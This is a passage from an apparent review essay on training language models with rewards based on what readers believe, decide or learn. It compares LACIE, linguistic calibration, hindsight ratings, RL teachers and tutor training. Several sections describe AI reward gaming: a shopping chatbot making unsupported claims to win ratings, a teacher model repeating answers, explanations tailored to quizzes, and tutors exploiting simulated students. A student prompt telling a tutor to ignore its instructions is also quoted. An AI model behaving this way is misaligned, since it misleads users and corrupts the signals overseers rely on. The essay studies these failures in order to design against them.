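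Familiar methods are more useful to a reader who has to continue the work than to one who wanted to learn something new. A checking reward leaves more room for new methods, but it can favour solutions that teach the reader little, such as the bare statement that 8,051 is 83 × 97. The decoupled game gives the solver the most freedom, because the translator can reach the same answer by a different route.

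None of these rewards measures what the weaker model learned, unlike rewards based on a listener's beliefs or a student's progress.

### Whether weak models can stand in for people

The strongest evidence that training a model to be followed by a weaker one also makes it clearer to people is that they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds of the prover-verifier game. Their judgements played no part in the training, so the improvement carried over from the small verifier to people. The effect may depend on the details of the game, because people's accuracy did not change significantly when Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. That result comes from the flawed pilot, but it gives some reason to doubt that anything that convinces a small model will also be clearer to people.

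Different small models seem to benefit from the same strong models' reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues ranked 12 strong models by transfer utility, which measures how much partial reasoning helps a weaker model. The rankings from two weak models had a correlation of 0.90, and a third, with 7 billion parameters, produced similar rankings. Developers therefore may not need to worry much about which small model they use, at least within this range. These results don't show that people would rank the strong models the same way.

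One experiment suggests that they might not. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning about the timing of events. The sources were DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning, summaries of it, explanations based on it, and short correct derivations produced by a program. R1's full reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, while the program's derivations were among the least effective. A hundred people then rated the reasoning, 25 for each kind, and their preferences were nearly the reverse:

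| Ratings out of 5 | R1's full reasoning | Program's derivations |
|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion" | 3.46 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding the task was | 4.65 | 2.31 |

This is weaker evidence against the bet than it first appears. Training on thousands of examples is different from following one solution, and text that works well for training can still be hard to follow. Bhambri and colleagues also collected people's ratings but didn't test what they understood. Still, the result shows that text can be useful to a small model without seeming clear to people.

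The 45-second limit was probably the main handicap for the people checking answers in Kirchner and colleagues' study, since most adults can solve grade-school problems if they have enough time. A patient reading about drug interactions may have plenty of time but lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. Clear steps may not be enough in such cases, just as they did not seem to help Roytburg and colleagues' small models check graduate-level science.

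People and small models also have different memory limits. As in Kernion's account of Claude's dense prose, even a small model can look back at text that a person has forgotten, so rewarding the writer when the small model succeeds does little to discourage writing that strains human memory. Using a weaker model as the reader would encourage the writer to spell out more steps, but that model could still look back at the text.

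Jiao and colleagues propose training with juniors matched to particular levels of human skill, but say that no general-purpose language models are matched closely enough yet. Smaller models are a poor substitute because their strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. A small model may know more chemistry than a patient but fail at a dose calculation the patient could do on paper. An explanation written for that model could devote three sentences to the arithmetic and leave the chemistry unexplained.

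## Rewarding what a reader believes or can do afterwards

Prover-verifier games and tandem training reward text that a weaker model can check or continue, even if that model learned nothing from it. Other methods base the reward on what the reader believes after reading, how the reader's decision turned out, or whether the reader can now solve a problem. During training, a language model nearly always stands in for the human reader.

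Some of these rewards depend only on warranted trust, which means that the reader trusts right answers and doubts wrong ones. A model can earn them with a text the reader doesn't understand. Other rewards require the reader to use what the text explained.

### Sounding sure only when right

Someone who asks a trivia question usually can't check the answer and has to judge it by how sure it sounds. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to sound sure only when they are right. The model being trained is the speaker, and a second model, the listener, decides whether to accept its answers.

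The team took 10,000 trivia questions with known answers and had a speaker model, Mistral 7B, write ten replies to each. They told the listener, also Mistral 7B, to ignore what it already knew, but it did not do so reliably, so they also deleted the answer from every reply. For example, the listener might see only that the speaker was confident in the deleted answer because it remembered reading about the event in school. A reply counted as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above the median of 0.66.

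The team then ranked the four possible results:

| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Best (tied) | Third |
| Wrong answer | Worst | Best (tied) |

Pairing better and worse replies to the same question gave about 14,000 training examples for direct preference optimisation, which usually learns from raters' choices but here learned from this ranking. The ranking treats a right answer and a wrong one that sounds suitably doubtful as equal, so training does not favour the right answer over the wrong one.

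On 1,000 new questions, the listener gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one 74% of the time, compared with 54% before training and 50% for guessing. Training the speaker for correctness without a listener reached only 58%. But the listener accepted only 55% of right answers, down from 76%, and the speaker left 25% of questions unanswered, up from about 1%.

Five people then judged the answers the model gave to 100 questions before and after training. The team presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a trivia game and left out any question whose answer the judge already knew.

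| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

These counts imply that d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to 1.1. The sample was small, but the drop in wrong answers accepted is too large to attribute to chance. People still accepted almost as many right answers as before, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Some of the rejected replies probably contained no answer, which made them easy to reject.

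The trained model hedged more when it was wrong, and its correct answers could be blunt. It explained why it placed the attack on Pearl Harbor in December with "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this tone annoying.

The listener never saw the answer, so the reward cannot depend on whether anyone understood it. This matters little for the date of a battle, which is easy to understand. But a correct explanation of why ibuprofen is risky with warfarin could earn the full reward by sounding authoritative, even if the patient couldn't follow it.

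### Scoring the reader's forecasts

Whether a reader accepts or rejects an answer is a crude measure of belief, because readers often need to know how likely a claim is to be true. A scoring rule gives a probability forecast a numerical score based on the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

The simplest example is the Brier score, which is a cost, so lower is better:

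Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Suppose the event happens 60% of the time. Forecasting 0.9 every time costs 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 on average, while forecasting 0.6 costs 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. No other forecast does better than 0.6. For a true probability p and a forecast f, the average cost is

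p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, and the forecast doesn't affect the second.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the average penalty in the same example would be 0.6(1 − f) + 0.4f = 0.6 − 0.2f. This is lowest when f is 1, so the rule would reward a forecast of certainty when the probability is only 0.6.

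A proper scoring rule also rewards knowledge. Suppose a writer gives every claim a 60% chance of being true, and 60% of the claims are true. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and their average penalty is 0.24. A better-informed writer could divide the same claims into two equal groups, giving one a 90% chance and the other 30%. If those figures are right, the average penalty is 0.09 for the first group, 0.21 for the second, and 0.15 overall.

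*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a proper scoring rule to the reader's forecast instead of the writer's. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer, so higher is better. This rule penalises a confident mistake more heavily than the Brier score, which is also proper. A reader who gives the right answer a 25% chance scores −1.4, and one who gives it a 0.01% chance scores −9.2.

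The team trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which did not normally attach probabilities to its claims. To teach it to do so, they first had it write eight texts on each topic. Another model, Claude 2, merged the eight into one paragraph and gave each claim a confidence based on how many of the texts contained it. The team then trained Llama 2 to imitate the merged paragraphs.

The team then trained Llama 2 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF. They turned each trivia question, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's apple barrel, into a request for a paragraph on the topic. Llama 2 wrote the paragraph, and a simulated reader, using only that text, listed the possible answers and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, with a penalty if the probabilities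 did not add up to 1.

The calibrated model's paragraph about the apple barrel gave a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, which is right, and 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. For another request, about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, a model trained only for factual accuracy wrote confidently, and wrongly, about the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated model also favoured a wrong answer but gave the right one, the silencer, a 25% chance. A reader who took each text literally would score −1.4 with the calibrated model's text and −9.2, the lowest score the team allowed, with the other model's.

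Crowdworkers read paragraphs from three models on 1,008 questions:

| Training | Paragraph's most likely answer was right | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| For factual accuracy only | 59.6% | 40.4 points |
| Imitation of merged paragraphs | 57.4% | 16.3 points |
| Imitation, then forecast reward | 60.1% | 11.6 points |

The gap in the first row is large because readers assumed that a paragraph without hedges was certain, so the gap equals the error rate. Almost any reasonable use of percentages would reduce it. Comparing the second and third rows is a better test of the forecast reward, which reduced the gap by 4.7 points. The margins of error for those two rows overlap, but the reduction was clearer in a larger test with a simulated reader and 11,313 questions, where the gap fell from 16.6 to 10.8 points.

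The crowdworkers saw the right answer and were told to read the paragraph literally and report how much confidence it expressed, not to make their own forecasts. The results therefore show that people can read these probabilities from the text, but not that they would believe them. Band and colleagues also discarded the work of five of the 15 crowdworkers because their readings began to differ sharply from Claude 2's. All five had passed an hour-long test, so carelessness is a plausible reason, but discarding their work also makes people's readings look more like the simulated reader's.

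The model's calibration carried over to short biographies, a task it had not been trained on. About 47% of its claims were true, compared with 40% for the model trained for factual accuracy, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy was 27 points instead of 60. Its accuracy was higher partly because it made less precise claims, which are easier to get right but tell the reader less.

This method's scoring rule would reward understanding if the reader had to work something out from the paragraph to forecast the answers to the questions. In the main experiments, however, the request for a paragraph contained the question, so the model could earn the reward by stating the answer with suitable confidence.

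### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Trivia questions have known answers, but advice often has to be judged by what happens when someone follows it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore asked raters to give ratings after seeing a simulated outcome. As in *Machine Bullshit*, the main setting was an online shop. A customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot which of three options had it.

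An immediate rating depends partly on what the customer expects, and the chatbot's claims shape that expectation. Suppose a television's listing doesn't give its resolution, and there is a one-in-three chance that it's 8K. If the chatbot says the television is 8K, the customer buys it and gives 5 out of 5. If the chatbot says the listing doesn't give the resolution, the customer buys nothing and gives a 3. Training on immediate ratings therefore favours the unsupported claim.

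Now suppose the customer rates the chatbot after the television arrives, giving a 5 if the television has 8K resolution and a 1 if it doesn't. The false claim gets an average rating of 2.3 and the honest reply still gets a 3, so training favours the honest reply.

The simulation that produces the outcome doesn't take the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't make the television better by praising it. The chatbot's messages affect the later rating mainly through what the customer decides to buy. The simulation can therefore be imperfect and still be useful, because the chatbot can't exploit its errors by misleading the customer.

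During training, Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. It chose the conversation with better service from each pair, which gave 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. The team tried both PPO and direct preference optimisation.

The measure of success was called true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Any other customer's score was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price they paid, so the maximum was 1. With Llama 2 7B and PPO, training on immediate ratings led to an average utility of −0.71 for simulated customers, even though their satisfaction ratings were close to the maximum. Training on ratings made in hindsight raised the average to 0.18, or 0.12 when the small model being trained also simulated the outcomes.

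The user study had 200 participants and used Llama 3 8B, trained with direct preference optimisation. Each participant shopped in one of ten scenarios with one of the chatbot's two versions, chose whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
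|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two versions' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to choose the version that served customers better. Participants' first ratings correlated with how well they had done when they used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but showed no significant correlation when they used the other version.

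The participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase and then read whether it had the required feature. Even this small amount of hindsight changed their ratings by more than a point when the chatbot had misled them.

Hindsight helps only if the rater learns the relevant facts. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, which the customer bought. The customer would then learn that the racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper dishwasher also had them. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the rater saw the facts about all the options, which would expose such an omission.

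This method rewards good decisions, and people can make good decisions without understanding the reasons. A customer who follows an honest recommendation can buy the right television without learning what 8K resolution is. For many purchases the customer wants only a good choice, but following the recommendation would not help them choose their next television without the chatbot.

### Explanations that a student model can learn from

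In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), the reader is a student that needs to learn how to solve problems. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a teacher model both a problem and its solution, so that it only had to explain how to get from one to the other. A student model then read the problem and the explanation. The reward was

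reward = how probable the student finds the solution − λ × how surprising the student finds the explanation

The first part comes from the probability that the student assigns to each token of the written solution. The second is a KL divergence computed at each token of the explanation. It compares the predictions of the teacher, which is given the solution, with those of a student given only the problem and the explanation so far. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this second part.

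An invented example shows why the second part is necessary. The problem is 17 × 24 and the solution is 408. One explanation is "The answer is 408". Another is that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the two add up to 408. The student is nearly certain of the solution after reading either one, so the first part of the reward is about the same for both.

A student that has seen only the problem might give "408" a 2% chance as the next token after "The answer is". If the teacher gives it a 100% chance, the divergence at that token is log(1/0.02), or about 3.9. In the longer explanation, the student might give each result an 80% chance, for a divergence of about 0.2 per result. The penalty therefore favours the explanation that the student can follow step by step.

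An average can hide one step that is impossible to follow in a long, otherwise easy text. Both parts of the reward therefore also count the worst single token, meaning the least probable one in the solution and the most surprising one in the explanation.

The teacher and student were both Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. The teacher wrote 64 explanations for each of about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, and training made the above-average explanations more likely. The team then used the trained teacher's explanations to train new students. They tested these students without explanations on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

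| Material used to train the student | Average score, 7B student | Average score, 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| Explanations from the 7B teacher | 49.5% | 73.2% |
| Explanations from a teacher trained without the surprise penalty | 34.1% | not tested |

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a much smaller teacher produced training material that was at least as useful. The smaller teacher's lead over R1 is less certain, because one of the three tests has only 30 problems, and the 7B students trained on the two sources differed by one problem on it.

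The last row is stronger evidence. Without the surprise penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it, and its students did worse than they would have with no training. So an explanation can make the answer certain without teaching anything that transfers to new problems.

Cetin and colleagues also checked whether the reward predicted learning. Before training the teacher with reinforcement learning, they had it write 16 explanations of every problem and sorted them by reward into 16 sets, from best to worst. They then trained a new student on each set. A set's rank correlated with its student's later score at over 0.89.

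This comes closer to measuring understanding than a listener's decision to accept an answer, because the student has to solve new problems without the explanation. But the student learns by adjusting its parameters on thousands of texts, which is different from reading one explanation once. The teacher's explanations were on average 39% longer than R1's edited reasoning. In one about how many sheets of paper a double-sided document needs, the teacher wrote "Wait, but wait" and rechecked a simple formula several times. That habit may be useful for a model to copy but tedious for a person to read, and the team did not test the explanations on people.

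The surprise penalty could also discourage some good teaching. A student that lacks an important idea will find it surprising at first, however clearly the teacher presents it. The penalty helps if the teacher responds by building up to the idea in small steps, but not if the teacher avoids the idea.

### Tutors rewarded for a student's success

A tutor has to teach over several turns and often has to hold back the answer. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, reward each message partly for how likely the student is to respond correctly in the next turn:

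score = λ × predicted chance of a correct response + (1 − λ) × teaching quality

A language model trained on tutoring dialogues predicts the student's response. GPT-4o grades teaching quality with a rubric whose criteria include whether the message identifies the mistake, offers a useful hint and avoids giving away the final answer. The team rescaled this grade to run from 0 to 1 and set λ to 0.5.

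Suppose a student has forgotten to double a number. Telling the student the final answer might give a 90% chance that their next response is correct but a quality score of 0.2, for an average of 0.55. Asking what "twice as many" means in the problem might give a 70% chance and a quality score of 0.9, for an average of 0.80. In this invented example, the hint scores higher even though the student is less likely to get the next response right.

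The team collected possible messages from human tutors and three language models, and scored them all. If the scores of two messages at the same point in a dialogue differed by more than 0.1, the pair became a training example for direct preference optimisation. The team used these pairs to train a tutor model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had first learned to imitate GPT-4o's messages.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct response | Teaching quality (1 to 10) |
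|---|---|---|
| Human crowdworkers | 45% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
| Llama, before training | 43% | 7.20 |
| Llama, after imitating GPT-4o | 47% | 8.93 |
| Llama, after preference training | 65% | 9.37 |

The same two models scored messages for training and produced the scores in this table, so some of the improvement may reflect those models' biases. GPT-3.5 also simulated the students in the original dialogues, and Scarlatos and colleagues describe the absence of real students as the study's most significant limitation. A human evaluation supported the quality of the tutor's messages but did not measure learning.

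The reward also measures only the student's next response. A tutor can make a correct response more likely by asking an easier question, but a student who correctly adds 3 and 4 may be no closer to solving the original problem. The rubric discourages making questions easier in this way but does not test whether the student could solve a similar problem alone.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor with reinforcement learning in simulated conversations with students. The 7-billion-parameter tutor needed no human-labelled data and performed about as well as larger commercial models such as LearnLM. The team could adjust how much the reward depended on good teaching versus whether the student solved the problem, which let them trace the best available combinations of the two. Some trade-off is to be expected, because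 the quickest way to get a student to the right answer is to reveal it.

### Understanding or warranted trust

The two invented answers to the patient on warfarin can be used to compare these rewards. Answers A and B both warned against ibuprofen, but only B explained why and also warned about naproxen.

| Method | What the reader does after reading | Which answer earns more |
|---|---|---|
| LACIE | Accepts or rejects the answer | Neither, if both sound equally sure |
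| Linguistic calibration | Forecasts the answer to a related question | Neither, if the question is about ibuprofen; B, if it is about naproxen |
| RLHS | Makes a decision, then rates the answer after seeing the outcome | Neither, if the patient just avoids ibuprofen; B, if the patient later considers naproxen |
| Reinforcement learning teachers | Predicts a written solution | B, if the solution includes the reasons |
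| Tutor training | Responds to the tutor | B, if a correct response requires the reasons |

LACIE rewards only warranted trust. For the other methods, the reader's task matters more than the training algorithm. Suppose readers are asked whether naproxen is unsafe with warfarin. A reader of answer A might put the chance at 50%, and a reader of answer B at 90%. Their Brier scores would be 0.25 and 0.01, so a forecast reward would strongly favour B. If the question were about ibuprofen, both could forecast 90% and earn equal rewards. A developer who wants to reward understanding therefore needs questions that readers can't answer by repeating the text or deferring to it. Readers of answer B could answer even the naproxen question from memory, because the answer names naproxen, but they couldn't do this with the earlier question about a new painkiller.

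None of these five methods used people's scores on a comprehension test as the training reward. In the evaluations, people judged answers for LACIE, read off probabilities for linguistic calibration and chose products for RLHS. The evaluation of the reinforcement learning teachers came closest to a test of understanding because it set new problems with no explanation to consult, but only language models took it.

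## How a comprehension reward can fail, and what it costs

Quiz scores would be a better reward than ratings, but a model could still learn to raise the scores without helping people understand. Tao discusses this danger in mathematics as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Quiz scores and understanding usually rise together when the writer isn't thinking about the quiz. But training generates thousands of variations and keeps whichever ones score well, including any that teach nothing.

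### Teaching to the quiz

A model can state the answers to likely questions without explaining them, or cover only the topics on the quiz. It can also leave out true complications, because readers find a simple rule easier to remember and apply. These omissions are hard to notice because quiz scores go up.

Suppose a borrower asks how to tell which of two loans will cost less. Explanation C says in one sentence to choose the loan with the lower interest rate. Explanation D adds that the total also depends on the fees and the length of the loan, and works through an example. The quiz shows pairs of loans and asks which is cheaper, but the loans in each pair have the same length and no fees.

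| Invented figures | Score without reading | Score after C | Score after D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz pairs: same length, no fees | 50% | 95% | 85% |
| Other pairs: the loan with the lower rate costs more | 50% | 10% | 75% |

C raises quiz scores by 45 points and D by 35, so training on the quiz favours C. But readers of C falsely believe that a loan with a lower rate is always cheaper. Someone who borrows £10,000 at 6% and repays it monthly over three years pays £952 in interest. At 5% over six years, the interest is £1,596. A reader of C would choose the second loan and pay £644 more.

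Now let a share h of the questions come from the second row. The average gains are

C: 45(1 − h) − 40h = 45 − 85h

D: 35(1 − h) + 25h = 35 − 10h

D gains more than C once h exceeds 2/15, about 13%. If one question in five is of this kind, D gains 33 points and C gains 28. A fairly small number of well-chosen questions can therefore reverse the direction of training.

Hiding the questions from the model, which Band and colleagues did not do, prevents it from copying the answers into its text. But the model still gets higher rewards for some texts than for others, and after thousands of quizzes about loans of equal length it would learn to write like C. The questions therefore also have to vary, with new cases and preferably several question writers. Inference questions and questions that the text leaves open are especially useful because they can show that readers have applied a rule too broadly.

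Asking readers how sure they are increases the penalty for a false rule. Under the Brier score, a reader of C who is 95% sure of the wrong loan receives a penalty of 0.90, compared with 0.25 for a reader who knows they are guessing.

None of this catches a misconception that no question writer suspected. A developer can find those by using teach-back with a few people, then write questions about each new mistake. Keeping some questions out of training also helps. If scores on the training questions keep rising while scores on the reserved ones stall, the model has probably begun to tailor its explanations to the training questions. A separate check for factual errors would flag C's rule as false, but it would pass a text that gave the rule only for loans of equal length and never mentioned other loans. Many readers of that text would still wrongly apply the rule to loans of different lengths,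 even though every sentence in it was true.

### Simulated readers who know too much

During training, a language model would have to take most of the quizzes in place of people. Education researchers, who use simulated students to train and test AI tutors, have the most experience with this substitution, and they have found several ways that simulated students differ from real ones.

In a 2025 study by Martynova and colleagues, teachers tutored simulated students. According to *StudentSim* (2026), the teachers found them too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next. Two participants in *TutorUp* (2025), a study of software for training human tutors, also called its simulated students "too smart". In 2026, Scarlatos and colleagues compared simulated students with real ones and found that they differed in how often they solved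 problems and in the kinds of errors they made. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the two groups also differed in how they learned.

Telling a model to act like a weaker student doesn't reliably fix this. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes a large 2025 study in which models told to imitate students at a particular level still performed well on tasks. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) discusses research on second-language reading in which such instructions could lower a model's scores but did not reliably reproduce learners' patterns of error. A simulated reader can therefore match people's average score and still make different mistakes.

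A gap between a simulated reader's scores and people's scores harms training only when it varies from one explanation to another. If the simulated reader scores 20 points higher than people on every explanation, the extra points cancel out, because reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the average.

One such difference is knowledge. In the warfarin example, only answer B mentioned naproxen. A simulated reader that already knows how similar naproxen is to ibuprofen can pass the naproxen question after reading either answer, so the reward no longer favours B. Another difference is attention. If people have a 2% chance of stopping after each sentence, about 92% will reach the fifth sentence and 45% the fortieth. A simulated reader takes in both sentences, so moving an urgent warning from the end of the answer to the beginning doesn't increase the reward.

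*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes testing whether a simulated student's misconception stays stable during a conversation. If the student drops it at the first contradiction, a tutor can earn the reward by saying "No, that's wrong", which may do little for a person who has believed something for years. The review also warns that a tutor trained against one simulated student can learn shortcuts that work only on that student.

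Researchers have started to build better substitutes. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an explicit boundary around what a simulated student may use at a given moment, including its concepts, strategies and gaps. *StudentSim* trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on that learner's unseen records. It also measures whether the simulator gives the corrected response after a tutor's guidance. Finding out whether the real student would have done so would require a controlled study with students.

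Developers would also have to keep comparing the simulated reader's scores with people's during training. A simulated reader may agree with people about the answers a model wrote at the start, but training then moves the model towards answers that reader overrates. Using several different simulated readers would make it harder for the model to benefit from one reader's errors, although they may all remember more of a text than people do and keep reading where people would stop.

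### One text for many readers

Even a perfect simulation of one reader can lead to text that suits another badly. In 2003, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described this problem as the expertise reversal effect, in which teaching that helps beginners can stop helping learners, or even hinder them, as they gain experience. In one of the team's earlier experiments with trainee electricians, beginners did better when circuit diagrams had explanations written into them, while experienced trainees did better with the diagrams alone. The usual account is that experts spend effort reading the extra text and matching it to what they already know.

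A reward averaged over readers hides differences in how much each group learns. Suppose a long explanation raises beginners' scores by 30 points and experts' by 0, while a short one raises both by 10. If half the readers are beginners, the long explanation raises scores by 15 points on average and the short one by 10. Training would push the model to write the long explanation for everyone, and the experts would learn nothing. If fewer than a third of readers were beginners, training would favor the short explanation instead.

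A developer can give the model some information about the reader and use a matching simulated reader for the reward. Another option is to let people choose how complex an answer should be. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, built a chat window with a slider that set an answer's complexity at one of five levels, from college student to senior researcher. Sixteen people, mostly academics in science and technology, used both this window and an ordinary one to explore subjects they knew little about.

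Thirteen of them valued the flexibility, and 13 found that the ordinary chatbot's answers varied in complexity, with sometimes too much jargon or detail and sometimes too little. Seven had typed instructions about the level they wanted. But ten found the slider's levels too similar. The team therefore tested whether models could write five distinct versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions. Each version was supposed to have more jargon, separate facts and text than the one before. The team counted a word as jargon if it was missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words.

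| Share of questions where the measure rose at all four steps | Jargon | Facts | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

These results are better than they look. Five versions in random order would rise at all four steps only once in 120 times, so the score of 51% in a later test is well above chance. Panigrahi and August describe it as close to chance, but chance is about 50% only for a single step. The models also had to distinguish a postdoctoral researcher from a senior one, which few human writers would find easy. The best score for jargon rose from 46% to 80% when the audiences ranged from a child to an expert.

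Length is a poor guide to difficulty here, because a simpler version sometimes needs more text to explain an idea in ordinary words. Models can also simplify when they shouldn't. In a case study in *ELI-Why* (2025), explanations tended to be oversimplified when the question closely resembled one on the forum Explain Like I'm Five, especially explanations meant for more educated readers.

Panigrahi and August asked people what they thought of the slider and measured the models' texts, so the results don't show that choosing a level improves comprehension. A reader may settle on the level that feels comfortable and mistake that ease for learning. To find out, researchers could let one group choose a level, assign levels to another group at random, and quiz both.

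### People who want only the answer

Some people don't want an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied how people choose when they can see an AI's prediction, an explanation of it, or both. Participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans, with an AI predicting which borrowers would fail to repay. When the explanation showed that the AI had marked down borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation.

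According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes the December 2025 version of the paper, about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see predictions but more likely to skip explanations. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, the two groups' rates of skipping explanations differed by about 10 percentage points. This gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender, so the participants with the repayment bonus seem to have been avoiding an uncomfortable fact rather than explanations in general.

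A second experiment removed the question of fairness, and people still undervalued explanations. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

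After this news, participants would pay 25.6% less for the explanation, even though it should have become more valuable to them. They could learn only from the explanation whether the gap had caused the label, which would be a reason to distrust it, or something else had, in which case the label might still be right. The amount they would pay rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenters guided them through the reasoning.

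Chan's participants judged an AI's decision about somebody else, which is different from asking a chatbot to explain inflation. Still, the second experiment gives a reason not to treat demand for explanations as a measure of their value in training. If people often fail to see when an explanation would help them, a model trained to give them what they choose will offer too few explanations.

A model rewarded for comprehension gain on every request would have a reason to lecture people who only want an answer, such as a cook who asks how many grams are in an ounce or an adult who wants a letter translated. There is a good case for giving them only the answer. People have limited time and can't learn everything they depend on, and unwanted teaching is condescending.

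Supporting understanding anyway is most justified when a mistake would be serious or would harm someone other than the user. A loan officer who skips the explanation saves a minute, but the borrower is harmed if the answer is wrong. A patient who knows only that ibuprofen is unsafe for them, and not why, may buy naproxen, a similar drug, next week without consulting a chatbot. Users who understand an answer can also more easily notice when it rests on a wrong assumption about their situation.

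Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules for their models leave room for both positions. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can infer that dependence isn't in their interest. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include an example in which a developer has told a mathematics tutor not to give complete solutions. When a student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the recommended reply keeps guiding the student through the steps. Later versions of either document may differ. Neither example settles what to do for the patient, who hasn't expressed a wish to learn but would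 benefit from one more fact.

A developer can limit the cost by charging for the reader's time:

reward = comprehension gain − c × minutes spent reading

If answer A takes 15 seconds to read and answer B takes 45, B's extra 25 points require another 30 seconds of reading. B still earns a higher reward if the developer sets the charge c below 50 points per minute. The developer could set c high for a unit conversion and low for advice about medicines, and could also limit the quiz to what the person needs for the current decision and the next similar one. In many cases, the model could then answer in the first sentence, add the one fact most likely to prevent a mistake, and offer the rest to anyone who wants it.

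### When the result is already certain

Understanding helps people catch mistakes, so it may seem less valuable when a computer has already ruled them out. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one were found and Lean checked it in full, would be the clearest test of this idea.

A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People verifying the result therefore still have to understand the statement, even if they don't understand the proof. For this reason, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) displays the five theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they express the intended claims.

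Progress on the proof itself was slower. Landymore reports that Alpöge had made the first version long partly as a joke and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, but a much shorter proof is not necessarily a clear one. Rubinstein also wrote a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. By November 22 it was 265 pages long but still a working draft, and it relied on 13 intermediate statements without proving them outright. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

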